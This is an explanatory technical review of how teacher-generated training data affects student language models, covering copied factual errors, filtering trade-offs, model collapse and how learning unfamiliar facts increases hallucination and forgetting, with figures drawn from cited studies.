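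A developer who likes a teacher's content but not its style can ask it to write differently. When Sun and colleagues told four open models to use plain text, the headings and lists disappeared, but most of the models' usual wording remained. The classifier still identified them 91.4% of the time, compared with 96.3% before.

Copying a detailed, confident style is riskier when the student knows much less than the teacher. A 72-billion-parameter teacher can often fill a long answer with facts it learned in pretraining, but an 8-billion-parameter student that has learned to write equally long answers may fill them with made-up details.

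## Factual errors copied from the teacher's answers

The simplest way for generated data to make a student model unreliable is for the teacher to write something false and the student to learn it. This can happen because the training loss doesn't depend on whether the teacher's answer is true.

A *Self-Instruct* researcher checked 200 sampled examples and found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task, 79% of the inputs suited the instruction, and only 58% of the outputs were acceptable. All three parts were valid in 54% of the examples. The requests were mostly sound, and the answers were the weak point. If the sample is representative, about 35,000 of the 82,439 outputs were unacceptable.

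Not all of these were factual errors, since an answer can also fail by ignoring part of the instruction. The researchers argue that most of the faulty examples were still partly correct or in the right format, so they could help a model learn to follow instructions, but the right format doesn't fix a factual error such as a wrong date. Having a better model rewrite the outputs produced a 10% gain, which suggests that the bad answers did some harm. The better model probably also wrote more clearly, though, so correcting errors explains only part of the gain.

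GPT-3 was also its own teacher here, so it probably already tended to give many of these false answers. A different teacher can introduce errors that the student would not have made.

### A study-abroad adviser trained on unchecked answers

*Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* (Hosen, 2025) traced a model's errors to its training data. To build a cheap adviser for students planning to study abroad, Hosen had Gemini 1.0 Pro, an early Google model, write 2,676 student-adviser conversations in 2024. Hosen then trained Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model that could already follow instructions, on 2,274 of them. The evaluation below comes from a 2026 revision of the paper.

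Hosen's software produced the students' questions by filling templates with random values, such as a country, a degree level and a source of funding. Some combinations made no sense. One question was about a master's degree in data science at Harvard Medical School, which offers no such degree, and Gemini answered as if it did. Other scripts checked the conversations for structure, duplicates, repetition, topic balance and length, but not for factual accuracy. Every conversation passed the structural check.

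Hosen compared the tuned and untuned models on 50 held-out questions. BERTScore, which uses embeddings to measure how similar two texts are, rose from 0.098 to 0.161 after tuning. The reference answers also came from Gemini, so the rise shows only that the tuned model had learned to write more like its teacher. In a blind comparison, a judge from the Claude Sonnet family preferred the untuned model on 46% of the questions and the tuned one on 18%, with the rest tied. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time.

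The judge gave the two models different accuracy scores on 18 questions, and Hosen checked the most sensitive of these against government, university and official programme pages. The tuned model had made confident factual errors on four questions where the untuned model had made none. It wrote that international students in Australia can join Medicare, the public health scheme, after six months. They generally cannot, and their visas require separate health cover. It also wrote that Harvard Medical School requires the GRE, a general test for graduate applicants, explained how to apply for a Stanford medical degree that does not exist, and listed scholarships for Brazilians in Bangladesh that Hosen could not confirm. Refusals do not explain the difference, because the untuned model declined or hedged on only two of the 50 questions and the tuned model on one.

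Hosen found all four kinds of error in the training answers. The closest match is the Medicare claim, which appears in the training data with a wait of 12 months instead of six. The other matches are looser. For the Stanford degree, for example, Hosen points to training answers that describe other non-existent programmes. The student therefore seems to have learned some specific false claims and a habit of describing any programme a question mentions, even if it does not exist.

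To estimate how common such errors were, Hosen had the same judge family examine 40 random training answers, with outside sources for the disputed claims. Eleven answers (28%) contained a clear error, and including less certain cases raises the total to 16 (40%). Because the sample is small, the true rate could be anywhere from 16% to 55%.

This small study had one author, one training run and one judge, and nobody confirmed the judge's verdicts on the 40 answers. The four errors came from questions on which the judge had already scored the models differently, so "four against none" is not an error rate for either model. Hosen also did not test whether the student got worse only on topics where the training data was wrong. That test would separate the effect of false answers from the effect of training itself. The teacher was weak even for 2024, so its error rate is a poor guide to those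 of current teachers.

### Error rates with stronger teachers

The most detailed recent audit is of medical data. *MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues, 2026) describes a training set of 533,888 medical questions and answers. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b wrote all the answers and nearly two-thirds of the questions, using prompts that four clinicians had helped to write. A clinician examined 60 items from an earlier version and rejected 10. Six of the 60 contained a factual error (10%, with a plausible range of 5% to 20%). That rate is well below the one in Hosen's data, but the two audits covered different fields and used different standards, so the gap is only weak evidence of progress.

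The researchers then revised the pipeline and had two model judges screen about 200 items from each part of the final dataset. Weighted by the size of each part, Gemini 3.6 Flash flagged 12.2% of items as poor on at least one clinical criterion, and Gemma 4 31B flagged 9.7%. The judges also flagged factual errors separately:

| Source of the questions | Flagged by Gemini | Flagged by Gemma |
|---|---|---|
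| Public medical question sets | 5.0% | 6.5% |
| Generated from examples in those sets | 9.5% | 6.5% |
| Generated from clinical guidelines | 14.0% | 13.1% |
| Generated patient cases | 26.0% | 8.0% |

These rates are uncertain because the judges disagreed by a factor of three on the patient cases and did badly on the 60 items the clinician had examined. Each judge found only three of the six factual errors and one of the four items with hallucinations. Gemini also flagged 17 of the 50 items the clinician had accepted, and Gemma flagged 11.

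Generated pretraining text has similar error rates. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) estimates from samples of 10,000 documents that 15.1% of generated documents contained a factual error when the generator had learned from a smaller collection, and 8.7% when it had learned from a larger one. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which covers the same experiment, reports a rate of 1.8% for real documents. The generated documents aren't answers to requests, but the result suggests that generators make fewer errors when they learn from more real text.

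### How training errors affect the student

A student trained on data with a 10% error rate can be wrong less than 10% of the time, because it already has knowledge from pretraining and correct answers can outweigh false ones. If nine training answers give the right date for a treaty and one gives a wrong date, the loss is lowest when the student gives the wrong date a probability of 10%. A student that always writes the most likely date will be right. But a teacher that has learned the wrong date will probably write it every time, so there will be no correct answers to outweigh it.

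In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) trained GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples about coding, finance, health or law, varying the share of correct answers from 10% to 90%. In finance, health and law, performance rose sharply between 10% and 25% correct and then levelled off. They conclude that at least half of the answers must be correct for the model to perform well consistently.

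The effect of lower error rates is less clear. The paper's abstract reports a dramatic loss of performance when 10% to 25% of the data is wrong, but its results section describes the effect as insignificant. Untuned GPT-4o did better than nearly all the tuned versions, but the researchers did not train a version on correct answers alone, so tuning itself may explain part of the difference. Two of the three authors work for Invisible Technologies, which sells training data and so benefits if developers worry about data quality.

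Training on flawed data can still improve a student model. After training on the medical dataset, Apertus-70B, an open Swiss model, averaged 54.6% on five medical benchmarks, up from 48.4%. We would expect such a gain when the teacher makes mistakes, but fewer than the student. However, three of the six students that Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues trained showed no clear gain on multiple-choice tests.

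### Ways to check an answer

Code and mathematics are the easiest to check. A developer can run generated code against tests, or compare the final result of a calculation with a known answer, and neither check depends on how plausible the answer sounds. Both can still miss errors, because faulty code can pass weak tests and faulty reasoning can reach the right number.

For factual prose, a developer needs a source to compare the answer with. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026) describes a common procedure, which its authors apply to hospital notes that models have rewritten. They split the generated note into single claims and test whether the original note supports each one. Precision is the share of claims that pass:

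$$\text{Precision} = \frac{1}{|C_S|} \sum_{c \in C_S} [N_H \models c]$$

Here $C_S$ is the set of claims in the generated note and $N_H$ is the original human-written note. The bracket equals 1 if the original supports the claim and 0 otherwise. Recall is the share of the original's claims that the generated note supports, so it falls when the model omits some of them.

Checking claims against a source works well for a rewrite, because the original document contains everything the new text should state. An open question may need many sources, and a claim missing from all of them could still be true. Some facts also change, so a teacher's answer about visas or admissions may be right when written but wrong by the time someone uses the student.

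Developers without a source can sample several answers from the teacher and keep the one that most samples support. This removes errors that vary between samples but not those the teacher makes consistently, which the medical data suggests are common. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b answer 194,496 multiple-choice questions with human-made answer keys, up to eight times each. On 8.4% of the questions it never chose the option in the key, and on 6.6% every recorded sample chose the same other option. A check based only on agreement would therefore have approved about four-fifths of these apparent failures, though some of the keys may be wrong.

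The researchers kept a question if at least one of the eight answers matched the key. This rule is lenient, since a model guessing at random among four options would meet it on 90% of questions. For the generated multiple-choice questions, gpt-oss-120b had also written the key, so a match showed that the model was consistent, not that it was right. Open-ended questions had no key, and the researchers did not filter them this way.

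Another option is to have a model judge the answers. In *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026), the prompt for factual checks tells the judge to be strict about errors but to lean toward accepting a statement when unsure. A judge is most likely to be unsure about obscure facts, which a teacher is also most likely to get wrong. *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, suggests removing sentences to which a stronger model assigns very low probability. That may catch garbled text, but the model can give a false date nearly the same probability as the true one. The survey also recommends having people review a sample, which at least lets developers estimate how many errors remain.

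### How filtering changes the task mix

A filter that removes some kinds of example more often than others also changes the task mix. If a fraction $s(t)$ of the examples of task $t$ pass the filter, the task's new share is

$$q'(t) = \frac{q(t)\,s(t)}{\sum_u q(u)\,s(u)}$$

Suppose 20% of a dataset is about obscure facts, and 40% of those examples pass a fact check, compared with 95% of the rest. The share of obscure facts then falls to 9.5%. The remaining answers are more accurate, but the student gets less practice on the questions where it most needs help.

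If developers can check only some tasks, filtering raises the share of unchecked examples. In the medical dataset, the filter removed 8% of the multiple-choice examples and none of the open-ended ones, so the open-ended share rose from 10.3% to 11.1%. A stricter filter, or a teacher that fails more often, would make the shift larger.

Removing wrong answers does not always improve the student model. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, generated 63,200 answers to reasoning problems, applied various filters and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 31,600 of the remaining answers. In the maths experiment, the model trained on answers verified by a GPT model scored 61.4 on maths tests, while the one trained on a random selection of the same size scored 64.8. Across maths, code and science, no answer filter clearly beat using all the answers.

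One possible explanation is that verification removes hard problems, because the teacher fails on them most often. Guha and colleagues did get better students when they selected questions that a model rated as difficult or that drew long answers. *OpenMMReasoner* (2025) reports that filtering answers by difficulty and length lowered performance on problems with text and images, and attributes the drop to less variety in the answers.

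A student can learn from a wrong solution to a maths problem, because many of its steps may still be sound, but it can learn much less from a false statement about who can join Medicare. The results on reasoning data are therefore weak evidence against filtering factual answers.

### When students become teachers

A student's answers can become training data for the next student, so errors can build up over several rounds. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call the resulting decline model collapse. Rare cases disappear first. Suppose a fact appears in one of every 10,000 documents a model writes, and each new model trains on 10,000 documents from the previous one. Even if every model copies the frequencies in its data perfectly, there is a 37% chance that the first dataset omits the fact and a 73% chance that it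 has disappeared by the fifth. Later models cannot recover a lost fact from this data.

Shumailov and colleagues trained OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia text, had it write a new dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. When they kept none of the original text, perplexity on real text rose from 20 to 28. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a higher value means worse predictions. When they included a random 10% of the original text in every round, performance declined only slightly, although these models also trained for twice as many passes over the data.

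A simple case shows why it helps to keep old data. Suppose each model estimates an average from $M$ observations with variance $\sigma^2$, then generates $M$ new observations around its estimate for the next model. If the new data replaces the old, every round adds a full sampling error. If the new data joins the old, the batch added in round $k$ is only $1/k$ of the total, so its error has only $1/k$ of the effect. After $n$ rounds, counting the first round on real data, the variance of the estimate is

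$$V_{\text{replace}} = \frac{n\sigma^2}{M}, \qquad V_{\text{keep}} = \frac{\sigma^2}{M} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{1}{k^2} < \frac{1.65\,\sigma^2}{M}$$

After ten rounds, the variance is 10 times its initial value if the data is replaced, but 1.55 times if it is kept. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) describes the same contrast in earlier research, where error grows without limit if each generation's data replaces the last but stays bounded if the data accumulates, even though the share of real data then falls toward zero.

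Researchers disagree about how much real data is needed to prevent collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion of generated data can cause collapse, but also reports that accumulating real data reduces the problem. *How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It* proves that gradually reducing the share of real data mixed into each generation fails in the long run. That seems to conflict with the results on accumulation, where the real share also shrinks. The results may differ depending on whether developers also keep the older generated data, which holds later models close to earlier ones.

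Keeping old data is less effective against consistent errors, such as a fact that every teacher gets wrong in the same way. In the example above, suppose every generated batch is also too high by the same amount $b$. After ten rounds, the estimate is too high by $9b$ if the data is replaced and by about $1.9b$ if it is kept, and in both cases the error continues to grow.

In *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 3 1B over repeated rounds on Wikipedia text, of which 25%, 50% or 100% was model-generated. They tested its factual knowledge with questions from five MMLU subjects, including history and geography. Accuracy fell while the answers were still fluent and correctly formatted. The decline began within the first few rounds with 100% generated text, but only in later rounds with 25%. When the training text was limited to material related to world religions,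 accuracy on that subject fell about 15 times more slowly. The study tested only one small model and trained it on encyclopedia passages, not answers to requests.

Instruction data rarely goes through such a closed loop. When the Allen Institute replaced older answers for Olmo 3, for example, it took the new ones from a stronger outside model. Developers also filter their data. In *Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs*, Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues found that accuracy fell consistently when they repeatedly continued a model's pretraining on mostly generated text, and that realistic filtering only partly reduced the effect. *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* proves that, under certain conditions, a model can avoid collapse without any real data by filtering its outputs according to its own confidence. But such a filter keeps false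 claims that the model makes confidently, as does checking for agreement between samples.

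## Training on answers the student does not know to be true

A correct training answer can also make a student model less reliable. If the answer states a fact that the student never learned in pretraining, it trains the student to assert things it has not learned, and the student may then do the same on other questions. The knowledge gap is the difference between what a training answer asserts and what the student learned in pretraining. This gap is often large in generated data, because developers usually choose a teacher with much more knowledge than the student.

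### How a true answer can teach guessing

Gao (2021) made this argument in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, before most generated data existed. It applies to models that learn by imitating human experts, as in instruction tuning on demonstrations. An expert acts on everything they know, but a model that imitates the expert's actions learns to act just as confidently without that knowledge.

Write $h$ for information that the expert has and the model lacks. The model's best possible imitation is then

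$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_h p(h \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, h)$$

Drawing an answer from this distribution is equivalent to guessing $h$ and then answering as if the guess were an observation. Gao was especially worried that nothing in the answer shows that the model guessed.

OpenAI co-founder John Schulman applied the argument to chatbots in a 2023 talk. According to The Decoder, he gave the example of a training question asking for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo. If the answer, "Solo", was not in the pretraining data, training on it teaches the model to make up answers, or hallucinate. Schulman predicted the same problem with data like Alpaca's, where a small model trained on ChatGPT's answers would learn to follow instructions but also to hallucinate more often.

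Here is an invented example. A dataset has 1,000 questions about where minor painters were born, and the teacher answers all of them correctly. The student knows 400 of the birthplaces. For the other 600 painters, it gives the true birthplace a probability of 10%, and before training it declines to answer half the time. The loss on an answer such as "She was born in Leeds" has two parts:

$$\ell = -\log p(\text{names a place} \mid x) - \log p(\text{Leeds} \mid x, \text{names a place})$$

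For an unfamiliar painter, the first part starts at 0.69 and the second at 2.30. All 1,000 examples lower the first part in the same way, so the student soon learns to name a place for any painter. The second part falls only as the student memorises individual painters, which does not help with painters outside the dataset.

The student now gets questions about 1,000 new painters, of whom it again knows 400. Before training, it would give 430 right answers and 270 wrong ones, and decline 300 times. After training, it gives 460 right answers and 540 wrong ones. Training has doubled the number of wrong answers, although the training data contained no false statements. A test that counts only right answers would show a small improvement.

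The student's token probabilities can still be accurate, giving Leeds about 10%, but the user sees only an unqualified statement that the painter was born there.

The student can also know more than its demonstrator, and Gao points out that it will then ask for information it does not need. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, applied this to models trained on GPT outputs, which may learn to decline questions they could have answered because the GPT model could not answer them.

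Goldberg also identified the central question, which is what a student learns when it trains on an answer it does not know. It may memorise the answer, which is harmless but not very useful, or it may generalise and learn to make things up. Some readers replied that tuning usually updates all the parameters, so the student could acquire the fact. Another pointed out that in OpenAI's InstructGPT research, the models trained only on demonstrations hallucinated less than the original GPT-3. That comparison is weak evidence here because it covered tasks such as summarising, where the request supplies the facts.

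### Imitating ChatGPT

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tested how much a weaker model could gain from ChatGPT's answers. They trained GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and two versions of LLaMA (7 and 13 billion) on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens, in a single pass.

Their broad dataset came from ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online. After they removed duplicates and conversations in other languages, it had about 50,000 conversations from ShareGPT, along with 27,000 answers from a research collection comparing ChatGPT with humans and 10,000 examples from chatbots on public Discord servers. The requests were varied: a typical request had a word-overlap score of only 8% with the request most similar to it, compared with 61% in Super-NaturalInstructions.

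They also built a narrow dataset modelled on Natural Questions, a test of short factual questions. They took ten questions and answers from the test's validation set and had ChatGPT write 6,000 more in the same form.

About 70 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk then compared the broad-data students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new requests, without knowing which model wrote which. They rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends but favored ChatGPT slightly more. The ratings soon stopped improving as training data was added, but they kept improving with larger base models.

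The benchmarks gave a different picture. Broad training did not improve accuracy on MMLU, on the coding test HumanEval or on Natural Questions, and sometimes reduced it. These are the accuracies on Natural Questions, where ChatGPT scored 31%:

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 20% |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10% | 15% |
| Generated factual questions | 22% | 27% |

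To explain the high ratings, Gudibande and colleagues measured how closely the students' style matched ChatGPT's. The last column compares two ChatGPT answers to the same request, which gives a rough ceiling.

| Measure | Untuned LLaMA | 20M tokens | 80M tokens | 150M tokens | ChatGPT again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 67% | 81% | 83% |
| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 42% | 48% | 55% |
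| Word overlap with ChatGPT's answer | 19.5 | 40.4 | 41.9 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

The student had fully acquired ChatGPT's authoritative tone by 20 million tokens, well before it learned when to write a list. In one example, ChatGPT and the best student both explained how one reinforcement learning method improves on another. Both answers opened with an overview, listed the differences and ended with a summary, but ChatGPT's was mostly correct and the student's was completely wrong. A rater who doesn't know the subject, or has only a minute or two, would probably miss the student's errors.

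### Two explanations for the lost accuracy

One explanation is the task mix. An answer on Natural Questions counts as right only if it exactly matches a short reference answer, while the broad data consisted mostly of long conversations. General questions made up 16% of that data, the same share as coding. Gudibande and colleagues blame the mismatch between conversational training data and the benchmarks.

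The result with generated factual questions supports this explanation. Those 6,000 answers also came from ChatGPT, and nearly all stated a fact, yet training on them raised accuracy by 5 points for the smaller model and 7 for the larger one. If unfamiliar facts were the main problem, this dataset should have done the most harm.

The knowledge gap could still have contributed. ChatGPT's score shows that it could answer many questions that LLaMA could not, and its long answers must have contained many claims that LLaMA had not learned. The generated factual questions may have been easier, since the ten examples that ChatGPT worked from were about things like the first Harry Potter film and the cast of *Gossip Girl*, which probably appeared in LLaMA's pretraining data. Training on such questions would mostly teach LLaMA to retrieve facts it had already learned.

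Gudibande and colleagues did not measure which facts LLaMA knew beforehand, so their results can't distinguish between the two explanations. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the test prompts included worked examples. Such examples would have shown the untuned model what a short answer looks like, giving it an advantage over a student trained on conversations.

### Sorting facts by what the student knows

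Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, made the separation by testing the student before training it. The student was PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google base model. The questions came from a database of facts, such as where a place is or who founded a company, and every training answer was correct.

They asked the untuned model each question with ten different prompts, each containing four worked examples. For each prompt they took the most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled ones, which makes 170 answers per question. They then sorted the questions into four categories:

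| Category | When the untuned model answers correctly | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Its most likely answer is right with every prompt | 24% |
| Maybe known | Its most likely answer is right with some prompts | 23% |
| Weakly known | Only some randomly sampled answers are right | 17% |
| Unknown | Never | 36% |

The researchers kept the size of the training set fixed and varied the share of unknown facts. The test questions were about other facts, so the student could answer them only from what it had learned in pretraining.

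The student learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. After five to ten passes over the data, when accuracy on new questions was highest, it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown examples made almost no difference to accuracy at that point. After 50 passes, the student had memorised everything and did worse than a student trained on the known examples alone. The drop in accuracy was larger when the data contained more unknown facts.

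A simple formula described the pattern well. If $f_K$ and $f_U$ are the known and unknown examples that the student has learned, each as a share of the dataset, then

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,f_K - 8.3\,f_U$$

in percentage points. When half of the data is unknown, learning that half should cost about 4.2 points. In the experiment, accuracy with such a dataset fell from 43.0% at its best to 38.8% at the end, which is also 4.2 points.

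Training on one category at a time shows what the student lost:

| Trained only on facts that were | All test questions, best point | All test questions, after 50 passes | Highly known questions, best point | Highly known questions, after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
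| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

A student can learn unknown facts from training, but only slowly, and learning them damages its other knowledge. After memorising such facts, the student got wrong 44% of the questions that the untuned model had answered correctly with every prompt. The most useful training facts were those the student half knew, probably because training on them made its recall more reliable.

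Gudibande and colleagues made only one pass over their data, so their students had probably memorised few new facts. The mismatch between conversational training data and the short answers expected by Natural Questions is therefore the likelier cause of the students' lower scores on that benchmark. But models can learn a confident tone without memorising facts, and these students did so early in the single pass. Asserting things confidently and losing old knowledge seem to be separate problems, and stopping training early prevents only the loss of knowledge.

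Gekhman and colleagues tested one model on short questions. They did not test long answers, where one training example can mix many known and unknown claims, or datasets that also include other kinds of task.

### Forgetting by interference

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment with open models and looked for the cause. They trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 highly known facts and 8,000 unknown ones. Accuracy on other highly known facts peaked at 93% within two passes, then fell to 78% as the student learned the unknown facts. When they left out the unknown facts, accuracy ended at 96%. Two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, ended 11 to 12 points below the same models trained without unknown facts. The losses were larger, at 18 to 21 points, on facts the models had only half known.

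The researchers compared three explanations. Schulman's explanation is that the student learns to answer whether or not it knows the answer. The second is that the model runs out of capacity, so new facts displace old ones. The third is interference, in which learning a new fact disturbs stored facts about similar things.

To tell these explanations apart, they invented places and taught the student which country each was in. Some places had names assembled from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The student learned both kinds perfectly. After a million invented facts, the name-like places reduced accuracy on real places by 39 points, but the codes reduced it by no more than 4. If the cause were a shortage of room, both kinds should have done similar damage.

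They also made hybrids by replacing one or two pieces of each invented name with pieces of code, then taught the student 10,000 facts of each kind. Similarity here means how close, on average, the untuned model's internal representations of the invented places are to those of real cities.

| Invented place names | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Random codes | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
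| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Kaplan and colleagues explain this by treating the model's store of facts as a single matrix. Each subject $x$, such as Milan, has a vector $k_x$, and each possible answer $y$, such as Italy, has a vector $u_y$. The model's score for an answer is $u_y^\top W k_x$, where $W$ holds all the stored facts together. A training step on a new subject $j$ with answer $a_j$ changes $W$, and so changes the score of answer $y$ for an old subject $h$ by

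$$\eta\,\big\langle u_y,\; u_{a_j} - \bar{u}_j \big\rangle\,\big\langle k_j, k_h \big\rangle$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar{u}_j$ is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction. The last factor is the overlap between the two subjects' vectors. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of Greece as an answer for Milan, because the vectors for Bergadena and Milan are similar. A random code's vector overlaps less with Milan's, so training on it changes the scores for Milan less.

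Each new fact disturbs a stored fact in a different direction, and many of these effects cancel out. In this account, the typical total disturbance therefore grows with the square root of the number of new facts, but in direct proportion to their overlap with old ones. A hundred times as many new facts would disturb a stored fact ten times as much. The model forgets the stored fact when the disturbance exceeds the right answer's original lead over the next most likely answer, which may be why half-known facts are the most fragile. The researchers treat the account as qualitative and use it only to predict which facts cause more forgetting.

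This is good evidence that interference causes the forgetting. It doesn't show that students lack the guessing habit Schulman described, because all the test questions concerned facts the student had known. In the painters example, the extra false statements come from questions the student could never answer. A student might also treat strange codes as a special case and confine any guessing habit to them.

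An earlier result suggests that both mechanisms may operate. Gekhman and colleagues also tested kinds of question that were not in the training data, such as who founded a company when the unknown facts were about where places are. Learning unknown facts still reduced accuracy on these questions, but only about a third as much. Interference should be weaker when questions overlap less with the training data, and a general habit of guessing could account for some of the remaining harm. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) also mentions a finding that newly learned answers become more likely even in irrelevant contexts.

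### The effect on Alpaca data

Ordinary instruction data mixes facts with other material, so the effect could be smaller there. To check, Kaplan and colleagues trained the same Qwen model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca. They used a larger model to find the examples that contained facts and turn them into short questions. They held some of these questions out of the analysis of the training set, kept the 229 that the untuned model knew well, and tested the student on those after every pass through the training data.

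Accuracy began at 82.1%, rose to 86.9% after three passes and fell to 79.5% after five. The 7.4-point fall from the peak matches the pattern in the controlled experiments, and stopping after three passes would have avoided it. But the student ended only 2.6 points below where it started, a difference of six questions that could easily be chance.

Forgetting therefore seems to be a minor problem for a small model trained briefly on Alpaca. But Alpaca's answers are short, and datasets with long, detailed answers from much stronger teachers probably contain more unfamiliar facts. This test also included only facts the student knew, so it would not detect an increase in confident guesses about things the student did not know.

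### Human answers can create the same gap

Gao's argument also applies when people write the answers. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) found in *FLAME* that human-written answers had a similar effect. They trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 requests with the best volunteer-written answers from Open Assistant, then asked it for biographies of 183 people. They scored the biographies with FActScore, the percentage of a text's claims that a reference source supports.

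| Model | FActScore | Correct claims per biography | False claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned, with five examples in the prompt | 53.1 | 15.3 | 13.5 |
| Trained on human answers | 44.7 | 21.1 | 26.8 |
| Trained on human answers, but on its own answers to factual requests | 49.5 | 19.9 | 19.5 |

Much of the decline came from longer answers. The model trained on human answers made about 19 more claims per biography than the untuned model, and only about 30% of the extra claims were correct. It had learned to write longer biographies than its knowledge could support, so this part of the decline was due as much to style as to unfamiliar facts.

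A smaller experiment by Lin and colleagues held the task constant. Giving Llama 2 7B access to a search system raised its FActScore on biographies from 39.1 to 55.4. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on biographies written with the search system and another on biographies written without it. The first copy scored 35.7 and the second 37.9, even though the first had more accurate training data. Using DPO to make the model prefer the search-based biographies to its own had a much larger effect, lowering its score to 23.5, with almost three false claims for every correct one.

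The size of the gap therefore depends on how much more the writer knows than the student, whether the writer is a person, a model or a model with a search engine. A teacher model similar to the student could leave a smaller gap than a well-informed human volunteer.

### Stronger students and reasoning models

Fewer of the teacher's claims are new to a student that already knows more. Gudibande and colleagues got larger gains from a bigger base model than from more ChatGPT data, and concluded that open developers should improve their base models first. Kaplan and colleagues' larger models also forgot somewhat less. Today's small models have been trained on far more text than the LLaMA models of 2023, so results from that time probably overstate the problem for common facts.

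But teachers have improved too, and small students can still get facts wrong, as Feuer and Hegde's Llama student did.

It is unclear how far these findings apply to students that reason before they answer, because Gekhman, Kaplan and their colleagues all tested models that answer directly. Kaplan and colleagues cite other research from 2026 in which reasoning helped models recall facts they had failed to produce, and suggest that tuning may sometimes damage recall without erasing the knowledge. If so, a reasoning student might recover some of what it seems to have forgotten. But a reasoning teacher often writes out steps for recalling and checking a fact, and a student could learn to write those steps without knowing the fact.

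### Using the student's own answers

A developer can avoid training the student on unfamiliar facts by having it write the training answers itself. Lin and colleagues did this for factual requests and kept the human answers for other requests, such as stories. For each factual request, they showed the untuned model five similar requests with human answers, had it write ten answers, and trained on those. This recovered more than half of the lost FActScore on biographies, as the table above shows. A model judge preferred the resulting student to the one trained entirely on human answers 51.2% of the time, so the two students followed instructions about equally well.

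The benefit varied with the test. FActScore rose from 38.6 to 41.4 on factual requests from the AlpacaEval set, but barely changed on a third set of knowledge questions. Using the model's own answers for every request reduced the win rate to 48.1%.

A model's own answers contain its own errors, so this method mostly avoids adding new ones. To improve on it, Lin and colleagues fact-checked several of the student's answers to each request and used DPO to train it toward the most accurate one. The full method, which includes this step, scored higher on all three tests than ordinary preference training. The model also tended to write less about obscure people, which is reasonable given how little information it has about them.

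When the request supplies the facts, the choice of teacher should matter less. In *Winning Big with Small Models*, Lewis, White and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B to answer questions from a television manual, using 416 questions and answers from either GPT-4o or Llama itself. GPT-4o corrected both sets. Human reviewers found hallucinations in 9 of 100 answers from the student trained on GPT-4o's data and 7 of 100 from the one trained on Llama's, compared with 13 of 100 from the untuned model. These counts are too small to distinguish the two students. Llama, which is free, therefore did about as well as a teacher as GPT-4o, a much stronger commercial model, though only with GPT-4o correcting its data.

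### Protecting what the student already knows

Sometimes the developer does want the student to learn new facts. Kaplan and colleagues used self-distillation for this. They trained the student for one pass on facts it already knew, so that it learned the format, and froze a copy. They then trained on all the facts with an additional penalty:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{frozen}} \,\|\, p_\theta\big)$$

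The first term is the usual loss on the training answers. The second grows as the student's token probabilities move away from those of the frozen copy, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. If the developer doesn't need the student to learn new facts, a simpler option is to update only its attention layers, which pass information between tokens. These are the results for the smallest model:

| Training method | Accuracy on other known facts | New facts learned |
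|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tuning | 78% | 95% |
| LoRA, which trains a small add-on | 83% | 95% |
| Self-distillation | 91% | 93% |
| Attention layers only | 93% | 1% |

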